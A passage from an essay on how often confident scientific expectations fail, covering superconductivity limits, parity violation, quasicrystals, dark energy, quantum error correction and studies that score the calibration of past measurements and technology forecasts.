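At the end of January 1986 the resistance of one of their copper oxides began to drop at 35 K. Their report met with scepticism in Europe and the United States. That autumn they also detected the material expelling a magnetic field, the other signature of a superconductor, and in November a group in Tokyo confirmed the result. Replacing barium with strontium raised the temperature at which superconductivity began to 40 K, and putting the original material under pressure raised it to 52 K. Early in 1987 a related compound containing yttrium reached 93 K, more than a century earlier than the old trend would have predicted. In March more than 1,800 physicists attended a session on the new materials that ran until 3.30 in the morning, according to CERN Courier, the magazine of the European particle physics laboratory.

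Copper oxides, or *cuprates*, disproved the claim that no material superconducts above 30 K. They didn't disprove a limit on superconductors that depend on phonons, because most researchers now think that something else pairs the electrons in cuprates. (If that is right, Müller and Bednorz found them by looking for a strong effect of vibrations that turned out not to be the main cause.)

The narrower limit lasted until 2001, when researchers found that magnesium diboride superconducts at 39 K. Phonons pair its electrons, and the coupling is not unusually strong, about 1 by the calculation that Moussa and Cohen cite. With that coupling and a Coulomb term of 0.1, McMillan's formula gives 39 K if the Debye temperature is about 670 K, roughly three times the 212 K in the first example. Boron is light and its bonds are stiff, and the vibrations that couple most strongly to the electrons stretch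 those bonds.

Boeri writes that magnesium diboride disproved the Cohen–Anderson limit. But its transition temperature of 39 K is just below McMillan's highest figure, 40 K, which he gave for different materials. Leggett treats the 40 K as a prediction for the vanadium–silicon compound, which fell far short of it. A scorer could therefore record one miss, two misses or none, depending on whose version of the limit they use.

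The *hydrides*, compounds rich in hydrogen, leave no such doubt. Hydrogen is the lightest element, and in 1968, the year of McMillan's formula, Neil Ashcroft suggested that metallic hydrogen could superconduct at high temperatures. He extended the idea to hydrogen-rich compounds under pressure in 2004. In 2014 theorists predicted high-temperature superconductivity in a compound of hydrogen and sulphur. Cartwright reports that a year later a group in Germany compressed hydrogen sulphide to 150 gigapascals, about 1.5 million times atmospheric pressure, and measured a Tc of 203 K. By 2019 other hydrides had reached 250–260 K, which Vishik and Pickett compare to the temperature of a household freezer.

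Hydrogen sulphide's superconductivity at 203 K would have astonished anyone who still believed in the 30 K limit. It would have been much less surprising to someone who had applied McMillan's formula to light atoms, because the formula gives 180 K for a Debye temperature of 1,500 K and a coupling of 2. The expectation that failed in 2015 was a popular summary of the theory, while the specialists' own calculation indicated that temperatures far above 30 K were possible.

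### What theory explains now

For phonon superconductors, physicists can now compute the vibrations and the coupling from a material's composition and crystal structure. Boeri estimates that the best methods predict Tc to within 5–10%. Such calculations explained the main peculiarities of magnesium diboride within two years of the discovery that it superconducts.

Theorists have also proposed better limits. Moussa and Cohen based theirs on the bare frequency, which is the frequency a crystal's vibrations would have if its electrons didn't lower it. As the actual frequency falls towards zero, the coupling grows and Tc approaches a maximum proportional to the bare frequency. Sadovskii puts that maximum at about 0.13 of the bare frequency, so a bare frequency of 1,500 K would allow a Tc of 195 K, and a room-temperature Tc would need a bare frequency of about 2,250 K.

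*Fundamental limits on the electron-phonon coupling and superconducting Tc* (2024) instead caps the coupling itself at 3.69 and concludes that a room-temperature superconductor needs strongly coupled vibrations with frequencies not far below 1,500 K. The two results use different frequencies, so their figures don't directly conflict. Both would allow room-temperature superconductivity in a material with fast enough vibrations, and neither applies to materials in which something other than phonons pairs the electrons.

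In *Heuristic bounds on superconductivity and how to exceed them*, Hofmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021) tested several proposed upper bounds on the temperature at which a material can superconduct, including one set at a fraction of a typical vibration frequency. For each bound, they constructed a theoretical model that can exceed it by any amount. They still consider the bounds useful in many situations. A forecaster can treat such a bound as a good guide to familiar materials, but it is weak evidence that a new material could not exceed it.

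Cuprates have been harder to explain. In ordinary metals, a theorist can replace the forces between individual electrons with an average. Vishik and Pickett explain that this fails in cuprates because the interactions are too strong, and that the mechanism of their superconductivity remains in dispute. Researchers also disagree about the states that appear when they change the composition or temperature, including a "strange metal" and the *pseudogap*, which appears above Tc. McRae (2026), in *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors*, reports new evidence that the pseudogap may compete with superconductivity instead of fostering it.

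A CERN Courier article published some thirty years after the discovery was more hopeful, and opened by saying that a theory was "within reach". It reported that most researchers believed they understood the mechanism at least qualitatively. In their view, short-range magnetic disturbances bind the electrons into pairs whose wave function changes sign when rotated by 90 degrees. Experiments established this sign change in the early 1990s, and it is the main reason for doubting that phonons are responsible. But Vishik and Pickett's account shows that there was still no agreed theory in 2026.

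A partial understanding can still help with prediction. In 1999 physicists predicted that nickel oxides would superconduct because they resemble cuprates, and in 2019 a Stanford group found that they did (Physics Today, *Nickelates provide answers about high temperature superconductivity and raise new questions*). A fair count of expert expectations would include this one, which held.

### Claims that failed

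Counting every announced breakthrough as an overturned expectation would make experts look worse than they were, because some of the announcements were wrong. In the 1970s Aleksander Rusakov saw signs of superconductivity in copper chloride at temperatures up to 90 K. Soviet authorities funded him generously, and other laboratories joined in. Mazin recalls that the effect became harder to observe as the samples improved. He now suspects that the bad samples contained traces of a real cuprate superconductor, but no one established this. In 2000 Hendrik Schön, then at Bell Labs, reported that he could make materials superconduct with an electric field. An inquiry later found that he had fabricated data.

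The best-known recent failures are claims of superconductivity at room temperature. In 2020 a group led by Ranga Dias at the University of Rochester reported in *Nature* that a compound of hydrogen, sulphur and carbon superconducted at about 15 °C under 267 gigapascals. The journal retracted the paper in 2022. In 2023 the group reported superconductivity at about 21 °C in a compound of lutetium, hydrogen and nitrogen, at only 1 gigapascal. *Nature* retracted that paper later the same year.

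In July 2023 a South Korean team announced LK-99, a lead-based mineral containing some copper, which they said superconducted above 100 °C at ordinary pressure. Videos of a sample partly floating above a magnet spread quickly. Within weeks other laboratories had made the material and found no superconductivity. They traced the reported sharp drop in resistance to an impurity, copper sulphide, which changes its structure near 104 °C. Ordinary magnetism could explain the partial floating.

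Experts had doubted Müller and Bednorz in 1986 too, so expert doubt alone could not have distinguished their true claim from the false ones, but replication did. The first cuprate was easy to make from common oxides in a furnace, and the Tokyo group confirmed the result about seven months after Müller and Bednorz submitted their paper. An investigator should count a surprise only after independent groups have reproduced it, and should leave a recent claim undecided until they have had a fair chance to try.

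Progress slowed after the field's large jump. The cuprate record at ordinary pressure reached 133 K in 1993 and stayed there for more than thirty years. In March 2026, Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues reported 151 K in the same mercury-based cuprate (*Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*). They squeezed it between diamonds and released the pressure rapidly at low temperature, which preserved a state that normally exists only under pressure.

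*Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature* (Dumé, 2026) reports that the material lasted for at least about three days at 77 K. Science News (2026) considers the finding credible but notes that the researchers measured a drop in resistance without confirming that it fell to zero. Even if the result holds, it raises the 1993 record by only 18 K, to a temperature still more than 140 K below room temperature. UC Davis cites an article in which Warren Pickett and other scientists find no physical law that rules out closing that gap.

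## How theory took in other unexpected discoveries

Physicists had to accept cuprates as a kind of superconductor that their best theory doesn't explain. Other surprises conflicted much less with theory. Some contradicted only an untested assumption or a definition, and at least one contradicted nothing in the theory. The less that would have to change for something to happen, the less weight a forecaster should give to the claim that it is impossible.

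### Parity violation

A physical process *conserves parity* if its mirror image is equally likely to happen. In the early 1950s nearly all physicists assumed that every process did. Experiments supported this for electromagnetism and for the strong force, which holds nuclei together, but nobody had tested it for the weak force, which causes a type of radioactivity called beta decay.

Then two particles, called tau and theta, turned out to have the same mass and lifetime. One decayed into three lighter particles called pions and the other into two, and if parity held, a single particle could not do both. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang reviewed the experiments on weak decays, found that none could have detected a parity violation, and proposed several that could.

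Chien-Shiung Wu carried one out with low-temperature specialists at the US National Bureau of Standards. They cooled radioactive cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, so that a magnetic field could line up the spins of its nuclei. They then compared how many electrons came out in the direction of the spin with how many came out in the opposite direction. In a mirror parallel to the spin axis, a nucleus spins the opposite way, but an electron moving up still moves up, so the two numbers would be equal if parity held. Wu's team found that more electrons came out opposite to the spin. By mid-January 1957, a second group had confirmed the violation with different particles.

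Wolfgang Pauli, a leading theorist, had written to a colleague that Wu was wasting her time and that he would bet a large sum that parity would hold. The colleague already knew the result when the letter arrived and didn't take the bet. Pauli was relieved, because he couldn't afford to lose the money, though he could risk his reputation. *Bet Quotes*, a collection of quotations, takes the story from the discussion after a talk Wu gave in 1994.

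Pauli's offer to bet is weaker evidence of his confidence than it seems, because he named no odds. An even bet makes sense for anyone who thinks they are more likely than not to win, but offering 20 to 1 only makes sense for someone at least 95% sure. Other physicists may have been less certain than Pauli sounded. One who worked on the problem told Web of Stories, an archive of recorded interviews, that the "big shots" had been hostile to the idea and that the result shocked many people, though not him, Feynman, Fermi or Dirac. But Fermi had died in 1954, before Lee and Yang wrote their paper, so the recollection is weak evidence of what physicists expected in 1956.

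The answer came about seven months after Lee and Yang's paper. Physicists gave up mirror symmetry for the weak force but kept it for the other forces, and by 1958 they had a new theory of the weak force that included the asymmetry.

### Quasicrystals

Textbooks used to define a crystal as an arrangement of atoms that repeats at regular distances in every direction. This limits the rotational symmetries a crystal can have, because a repeating pattern can look the same after a turn through an angle θ only if 2 cos θ is a whole number.

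The proof starts from the fact that the turn carries every point of the repeating grid to another grid point. This means a table of whole numbers describes the turn in the grid's own coordinates. For a flat pattern and a turn of angle θ, the diagonal entries of that table add up to 2 cos θ in any coordinates, so 2 cos θ must be a whole number. It can only be 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2, which correspond to no turn and to turns of 60°, 90°, 120° and 180°. Fivefold symmetry needs a turn of 72°, for which 2 cos θ is about 0.618, and tenfold symmetry needs 36°, for which it is about 1.618, so a repeating pattern can have neither. The same restriction applies in three dimensions.

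In April 1982 Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist visiting the National Bureau of Standards, fired electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The electrons formed a pattern of sharp spots with tenfold symmetry. Sharp spots mean that the atoms are strictly ordered over long distances, and the textbooks assumed that such order required a repeating structure, which cannot have tenfold symmetry. Many colleagues suspected that several ordinary crystals had grown together at angles and only appeared to have this symmetry. The chemist Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, defended an explanation of this kind until he died in 1994.

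Shechtman and three co-authors published the result in November 1984. Mathematicians already had the idea needed to explain it. In the 1970s Roger Penrose had found two shapes that cover a plane in an orderly pattern that never repeats, and in 1982 the crystallographer Alan Mackay showed that such a pattern would produce sharp spots with tenfold symmetry. Theorists published a model of these *quasicrystals* within weeks of Shechtman's paper. The theorem about repeating patterns still holds, but in 1992 the International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal to include any solid with an essentially sharp pattern of spots.

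### The accelerating universe

Astronomers have thought since the 1920s that the universe is expanding. They expected the gravity of its matter to slow the expansion (Schilling 2026, *Dark energy could be fading*). In the 1990s two teams set out to measure the slowdown with Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars of nearly equal brightness, which look fainter the farther away they are. In 1998 both reported that distant supernovae were fainter than they would have been even if the expansion had never slowed, which meant that it was speeding up.

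General relativity allows for this because pressure, as well as mass, produces gravity. The expansion slows if the sum of ρ + 3P over everything in the universe is positive and speeds up if it is negative, where ρ is density and P is pressure in matching units. Matter has almost no pressure, so it contributes about ρ. A *cosmological constant*, an energy that belongs to empty space, has a pressure of −ρ, so it contributes ρ − 3ρ = −2ρ. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (Lahav and Shah, 2026) puts today's universe at about 30% matter and 70% cosmological constant. The sum is then 0.3 − 2 × 0.7 = −1.1, so the expansion speeds up.

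Einstein introduced this constant in 1917 to obtain a universe that neither grew nor shrank, and he dropped it when astronomers found that the universe was expanding. Most cosmologists then set it to zero, but a minority argued that the universe had to contain some extra energy. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) describes how the cosmologist Joshua Frieman and a colleague planned a workshop on this "missing energy" in 1997 and at first attracted a few dozen people. After the announcements of early 1998, many more people wanted to come, including television crews.

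Most cosmologists accepted the acceleration within a few years, and the leaders of the two teams won the Nobel Prize in 2011. But putting the cosmological constant back did not explain its size. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* that simple estimates from quantum theory exceed the observed value by many orders of magnitude.

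### Does dark energy vary?

The restored constant is now under test itself. Cosmologists use *dark energy* as a general name for whatever drives the acceleration, and describe it by w, the ratio of its pressure to its density. A cosmological constant has w = −1 at all times. To look for change, they usually fit

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. The present value of w is w₀, and wₐ measures how much it has changed.

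The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona maps galaxies and uses a characteristic spacing between them to measure distances. In *DESI DR2 Results II*, Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) analysed three years of its data, covering more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, these data favoured varying dark energy over a constant at 3.1 standard deviations (3.1σ). Adding supernova data gave between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on which of three collections the team used. In the 4.2σ fit, w₀ is −0.75 and wₐ is −0.86, so w was −1.18 when the universe was half its present size. If that fit is right, dark energy grew stronger for a long time and weakened more recently.

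The highest figures have since come down. Lahav and Shah report that better calibration of the supernovae cut the 4.2σ to 3.2σ. Abbott and colleagues found 2.2σ in the six years of data from a separate project, the Dark Energy Survey, and 3.0σ after adding DESI and the microwave background. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, merged two of the supernova collections into one of 2,884 supernovae and found 3.3σ or 3.1σ, depending on the statistical method. *SPT-3G D1* (2026) uses the South Pole Telescope's new measurements and finds less than 3σ with two of the three supernova collections.

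If dark energy were constant and every instrument behaved as expected, chance would produce a result of 3.2σ or more about once in 730 tries. But Lahav and Shah estimate that the same evidence favours varying dark energy over a constant by only 5 to 1, because the more flexible theory could also have fitted many other outcomes. Someone who had started at 10 to 1 in favour of the constant would still favour it by 2 to 1. Physicists normally wait for 5σ before claiming a discovery.

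Specialists disagree about the result. Schilling quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, who is "very convinced". He also quotes George Efstathiou of Cambridge, who says the team claims only a 1 in 50,000 chance of a fluke, but he is even more confident that their interpretation is wrong.

Lahav and Shah find serious arguments for and against varying dark energy. Laboratory experiments put the combined mass of the three kinds of neutrino at 0.058 electronvolts or more, but if dark energy is constant, the cosmological data imply less than 0.048. Allowing dark energy to vary raises that upper limit to 0.129 and removes the conflict. But fits that assume an unchanging w keep giving a value close to −1, which would be a strange coincidence if dark energy really varied.

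DESI has completed its five-year survey of 47 million galaxies and quasars. The first papers on the full data should appear by 2027, according to *Κοσμική ανατροπή* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. For now, the expectation that dark energy is constant should count as undecided.

### Quantum error correction

A *qubit*, the quantum version of a bit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, but even a slight outside disturbance can spoil that combination. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. Physicists such as Rolf Landauer and William Unruh warned that noise would ruin any long calculation.

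They had good reasons. An ordinary computer can protect a bit by keeping several copies and taking a majority vote. According to *Quantum Computing* (2026), that won't work for qubits because the no-cloning theorem rules out copying an unknown quantum state, and because errors are continuous, so a qubit can drift by any small amount instead of flipping. Measuring a qubit to check it would also destroy the combination of 0 and 1 that it was meant to preserve.

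In 1995 Shor found a way round all three problems. His code spreads the state of one *logical* qubit over nine physical ones, so no single physical qubit holds it. The computer measures only comparisons, such as whether two qubits agree, which show errors without revealing the state. The measurement also turns a small drift into either no error or a complete flip, which the computer can undo. Other researchers soon reduced the number of physical qubits to five, the smallest possible.

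The correcting operations introduce errors of their own, so it wasn't obvious that the scheme would help. In the next two years, theorists proved that it does if the physical error rate is below a *threshold*. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction* (2026) puts the threshold at about 1% for the codes it simulates. If the error rate is higher than that, encoding adds more errors than it removes. *El Agente Cuantico* (2025) notes that computations below the threshold can in principle be arbitrarily long.

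According to *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* (2025), the logical error rate falls in proportion to

(p / p_th)^((d + 1)/2),

where p is the physical error rate, p_th is the threshold and d is the *distance*, a measure of how many physical errors it takes to corrupt the logical qubit undetected. If p is a tenth of the threshold, this factor is 1/100 at distance 3 and 1/1,000 at distance 5. If p is twice the threshold, it is 4 at distance 3 and 8 at distance 5, so a bigger code makes things worse.

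Experimenters needed far longer than theorists. A Google group reported an error rate clearly below the threshold in 2024, nearly thirty years after Shor's code. Groups working with other machines have since reported similar results:

- *Neutral atoms.* The experiments in *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* cut the error per round of correction by a factor of 2.14 when the distance rose from 3 to 5.
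- *An IBM superconducting processor.* *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) also reports fewer errors at a larger distance.
- *Trapped ions.* Lavasani (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, reports a reduction by a factor of about 9 on a Quantinuum machine, to about 7 errors per 100,000 logical two-qubit operations.

A calculation with a million operations needs an error rate of roughly one in a million. If each further step in distance also cut the error rate by a factor of 9, two more steps, to distance 9, would lower it from 7 in 100,000 to slightly less than one in a million. But the uncertainty range for that factor is 6 to 17. The trapped-ion test also used only *Clifford* operations, a restricted set that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently.

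The objection that noise makes long quantum calculations impossible in principle lasted about two years, and physicists answered it without changing quantum mechanics. The no-cloning theorem still holds. The sceptics had inferred that a quantum state cannot be protected because it cannot be copied, which doesn't follow. An investigator should score separately whether anyone will build a large and useful quantum computer.

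### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos sent from CERN, near Geneva, reached a detector in Italy, 730 kilometres away, about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The statistical significance was about 6σ, well above anything yet reported for varying dark energy.

The expectation that nothing travels faster than light rested on a century of tests of special relativity. A more direct comparison came from 1987, when astronomers detected both neutrinos and light from a star that exploded about 168,000 light years away. OPERA's neutrinos appeared to be faster than light by 25 parts in a million. At that speed, the star's neutrinos would have arrived about four years before its light (168,000 × 0.000025 = 4.2). They arrived only a few hours before it, as astronomers expect, because light takes longer to escape from the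 star. The 1987 neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's, so the comparison was strong evidence against OPERA's result but did not rule it out.

OPERA's physicists had searched for a mistake for months without finding one, and they asked others to check the result rather than claiming to have refuted Einstein. Early in 2012 they discovered a badly connected optical cable in the timing system. Another detector in the same laboratory then measured the neutrinos' speed and found it consistent with the speed of light. OPERA's corrected result agreed by June, nine months after the announcement.

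A significance of 6σ only means that random variation is an unlikely explanation. A loose cable shifts every measurement the same way, so more data would have made the wrong answer look more certain. People who doubt that dark energy varies suspect an error of this kind in the supernova data, although Camilleri and colleagues think there are good explanations for the differences critics have pointed to.

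### What "impossible" rested on

| What happened to the theory | Case | How long it took | What to ask about a similar "impossible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An untested assumption failed | Parity | Seven months from the question to the answer | Has anyone tested it in this setting? |
| A definition widened | Quasicrystals | Ten years from the observation to the new definition | Does the thing in question meet the definition? |
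| A known term returned | Accelerating universe | A few years | Did evidence exclude the term, or did people leave it out for simplicity? |
| The theory already allowed the result | Quantum error correction | Two years in theory, nearly thirty in the laboratory | Is there a proof, or does nobody yet know how? |
| The expectation held | Faster-than-light neutrinos | Nine months | How many independent results would have to be wrong? |

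An assumption that has passed tests in one setting deserves only moderate trust in another. After mirror symmetry was found to fail in the weak force in 1957, many physicists adopted a weaker symmetry, which combines mirror reflection with swapping matter for antimatter. In 1964 that was found to fail in the weak force too. A third version, which also reverses time, has passed every test so far.

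Forecasters can fully trust a proof for cases that meet its conditions, but they can't use it to judge other cases. It is hard to notice when the conditions are narrower than the claim. Crystallographers missed this because they treated order and repetition as the same thing. When experts have dropped a term from a theory for simplicity, forecasters should assign some probability to its return, and more if a minority of specialists already wants to restore it.

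Without a proof, "impossible" may only mean that nobody has found a way, and how much trust the claim deserves depends on how many capable people have looked and for how long. When Shor published his error-correcting code, people had been worrying seriously about noise in quantum computers for only about a year. Fission is similar, because the known masses of nuclei already implied that splitting a heavy one would release energy. A claim of impossibility deserves the most trust when many independent experiments support it and a single faulty instrument could explain the exception.

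These distinctions are easier to draw in hindsight. Lee and Yang did recognize that parity conservation was untested in weak interactions before anyone knew whether it held. But a careful forecaster in early 1995 could have taken the no-cloning theorem as proof that quantum error correction was impossible, and so put the case in the wrong row. Some cases also fit more than one row.

Four of the five expectations failed or had to change, but that fraction comes from picking well-known upsets and adding one well-known false alarm, so it can't serve as a base rate.

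### A study of 750 major discoveries

*Predictable serendipity* (2026), a study from the London School of Economics, examines a much larger collection of more than 750 major discoveries from all fields of science. They include all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel Prize between 1901 and 2022, according to *Serendipity Revisited* (2026), a blog post about the study. The others come from leading textbooks and "top 100" lists of great scientists.

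The study counts about one in six discoveries as serendipitous, meaning that someone reported a serendipitous moment, broadly an unexpected observation that nobody was looking for. Times Higher Education mentions observers who attribute as many as half of all discoveries to serendipity. The estimates may differ largely because they define serendipity differently, since nearly every discovery involves some luck but few begin with a reported accident.

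The study's main claim is that new tools explain the apparent luck. An improved microscope revealed cells, a discharge tube led to X-rays, and a better spectrograph detected the first planet outside the solar system. Other researchers with the same tool could have made the same finding, usually soon after the tool appeared. The study's summary presents this as the general pattern but gives no percentage. Nextory's *The Engine of Scientific Discovery*, a bookseller's page for a book on the same discoveries, goes further and credits a new method or instrument with triggering each of the roughly 750.

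That claim is hard to test if "method" is defined broadly. Shor's code needed no new instrument, but one could call it a new method, and by that standard almost any advance would fit the claim. Shechtman used an electron microscope, a type of instrument that was then about fifty years old.

The sample also contains only successes. To estimate the chance that a new tool will produce a major discovery, someone would have to list new tools first and then count how many produced one.

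If the figure of one in six also holds for the Nobel discoveries alone, about 89 of the 533 were serendipitous, or roughly three every four years across all the prize-winning sciences. This rate measures how often celebrated accidental discoveries occur, not how likely a given expert expectation is to fail.

The link with tools still helps forecasters decide where to look. A forecaster should be less confident in experts' expectations when a field has just gained a much better instrument, because some of them will be properly tested for the first time. They may well prove correct, as the prediction of the Higgs boson did at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator ever built.

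## Counting misses in collections of past forecasts

Researchers can score every forecast in a set of old forecasts instead of collecting famous upsets. They can count how many true values fell outside the ranges forecasters gave for quantities, or how many of the events forecasters predicted happened.

### Values outside the stated range

The surprise index, the share of true values that fall outside 98% ranges, should be about 2%. But scientists usually report a standard deviation, a measure of how widely they expect results to scatter, instead of a 98% range. In 1986 Henrion and Fischhoff adapted the index to such reports by counting a new measurement as a surprise if it differed from the old one by more than 2.3 times the old standard deviation. On the normal curve, the usual bell-shaped model of random error, about 2% of values lie that far from the centre. If a laboratory reports 50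 with a standard deviation of 2, a later result below 45.4 or above 54.6 is a surprise.

Henrion and Fischhoff applied this test to the history of physical constants such as the speed of light. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, put the resulting index at about 10% to 40%. Physicists routinely analyse their errors, yet later results surprised them five to twenty times as often as their stated uncertainties implied.

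In elicitation studies, researchers ask people to give ranges for quantities they can check. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that typically 20–45% of true values fall outside the 98% ranges, instead of the expected 2%, for experts as well as lay people. The same studies ask for an interquartile range, which should contain the true value half the time, but 55–75% of true values fall outside it. In Alpert and Raiffa's experiments, quoted in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), twice as many values fell outside the interquartile range as inside.

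People therefore judge the middle of a distribution much better than its ends. In Alpert and Raiffa's data, misses of the interquartile range were only about a third too common (67% instead of 50%), whereas misses of a 98% range, the kind that correspond to overturned expectations, are typically 10 to 22 times too common. Alpert and Raiffa doubted that telling everyone to give wider ranges would be enough, because the error varied so much between people and between questions.

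Weather forecasters are well calibrated, probably because they make many similar forecasts and soon learn the results. Doctors estimate their patients' chances of survival reasonably well, but financial analysts greatly overestimate the growth of company earnings. A technology forecaster who looks twenty years ahead may learn only one or two results in a career.

### How far out the misses lie

The surprise index treats a miss by 3 standard deviations and a miss by 30 as the same thing. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, also measured the size of the misses. He collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from particle physics, nuclear physics, medicine and comparisons between laboratories. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity he calculated

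z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²),

where x₁ and x₂ are the two results and u₁ and u₂ are their standard uncertainties, meaning the standard deviations that the scientists reported. If one team finds 10.0 ± 0.3 and another finds 11.0 ± 0.4, the combined uncertainty is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, so z is 2. The formula compares measurements with one another, so nobody has to know the true value.

| Measurements | z above 2 | z above 5 | z above 10 |
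|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Normal curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% | practically never |

Student's t distribution fitted these data best. It resembles the normal curve but has an extra number, the *degrees of freedom* ν, that sets how heavy its tails are. Far from the centre, the chance of exceeding z is proportional to 1/z^ν, so doubling the distance cuts the chance to a quarter if ν is 2 and to an eighth if ν is 3. On the normal curve, going from 5 to 10 standard deviations divides the chance by almost 40 million billion.

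Bailey's fits gave roughly 2 to 3 degrees of freedom in most fields. With 2 degrees of freedom, the middle half of the distribution is only about 20% wider than on the normal curve, but a 98% range extends 7.0 standard uncertainties each way instead of 2.3. A scientist could therefore estimate typical scatter almost correctly and still badly underestimate the size of extreme errors.

For physical constants, 7.8% of pairs of measurements disagree by more than five standard uncertainties, about 140,000 times the rate expected under a normal distribution. But the set covers only seven constants, and 89 of its 320 measurements are of Newton's gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure. When those 89 are excluded, the tails are lighter and ν rises from 1.8 to 3.2.

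Bailey attributes most of the heavy tails to undetected faults in the measurements. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute reported a gravitational constant 50 standard deviations from the accepted value. The team took eight years to find the cause, a plausible but false assumption about part of the apparatus. At its American counterpart, a ring that positioned radioactive samples slipped slowly over 35 years and spoiled several half-life measurements. Scientists look for such faults by repeating the measurement under different conditions, but they can make only a few independent checks.

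Bailey also considered whether selective publication or poor data from older studies could explain the tails. If errors were normally distributed, journals would have to reject millions of studies for each false result they published at five standard deviations. Measurements made after 2000 have similar tails in most fields, so poor older data are not the cause either.

The best results came from six leading national laboratories measuring physical standards. Their ν was about 10, and Bailey estimates that about 0.1% of results of this quality differ by more than five standard uncertainties, which is still about a thousand times the rate under a normal distribution. When the same laboratories analysed chemical samples, ν was only about 2.

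### From measurements to forecasts

Measurement errors are only an analogy for errors in technology forecasts. The speed of light doesn't change between measurements, but the price of batteries in 2040 depends on inventions, laws and investments that nobody has made yet. A forecast can also influence its own outcome, for instance by persuading a government to fund the technology. And a forecast for 2040 can be checked against only one outcome, whereas another laboratory can repeat a measurement.

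Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a comparison that includes nearly 400 projections of energy demand in 1990, which Shlyakhter and his colleagues had examined earlier. The US Department of Energy published the projections in 1983, 1985 and 1987, each with a lower, a central and an upper value.

Shlyakhter assumed that errors follow a normal curve whose true spread is t times the reported one. The factor t varies from case to case but is never below 1, and its average is about 1 + 0.8u, where u is a parameter fitted to the data. A u of about 1 fits physical measurements and a u of about 3 fits energy and population projections, so the true spread averaged about 1.8 times the reported one for measurements and 3.4 times for projections. At 2.3 reported standard deviations, the formula gives a surprise index of about 19% for measurements and 42% for projections.

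The 1987 projections were generally closer to the truth than the 1983 ones, but the forecasters had also become more confident and given narrower ranges. The errors and the ranges shrank at about the same pace, so the errors were no smaller relative to the stated ranges.

The department never said how likely the outcome was to fall within its ranges, so the analysts assumed 68%, which they considered cautious. If the department meant the ranges only as plausible scenarios, the figures overstate the forecasters' overconfidence. The forecasts also covered demand and population rather than technology. Still, long-range technology forecasts are unlikely to have lighter tails than measurements of constants, so a forecaster should expect heavy tails without adopting Bailey's percentages.

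A surprise index for technology forecasts would directly measure how often outcomes overturn expectations about quantities, by counting those that land above or below the forecast range. It needs forecasts that gave ranges, and few did. It can't cover flat predictions that something won't happen or developments that nobody asked about, and a forecaster can bring it down to zero by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

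### Predictions that came true

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For a 2002 paper, Richard Albright had eight people with scientific and industrial experience rate each prediction from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", and a 5 meant an absurd one. Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower.

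About 45% of the predictions passed, according to a review by Muehlhauser (2017). The best-rated predictions included widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and generating power.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 80% of the predictions in computing and communications were correct, but less than about 50% in all other fields. Albright suggested that by 1967 computing and communications had shown steady trends in capability and cost that forecasters could extend.

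Whether the failures were overturned expectations depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that for each innovation a responsible person could be found who would call it very likely, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser found it hard to believe that they expected so many radical predictions to come true. But the book also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which the two would have bet at even money, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If Kahn and Wiener thought the other hundred were more likely than these, they must have given each of them more than 83%.

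On that reading, they expected fewer than 17 failures and got about 55, and Muehlhauser concluded that they were hugely overconfident. Each failure would then count as an overturned expectation, giving a rate of about 55%. But the probabilities come from a loose remark about a different list, and some of the innovations may only have been late. The failures are also all downward surprises, because a prediction that something will happen can fail only if it doesn't happen in time. Such a list therefore can't be used to estimate how often technologies arrive when forecasters didn't expect them to.

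Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, tested forecasts made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They took 81 statements, such as "a tank munition will be laser-guided", from five sources, including an official army project and a novel. Ten senior army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true). A statement counted as true if, by 2020, any technologically advanced country had tested a finished system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally.

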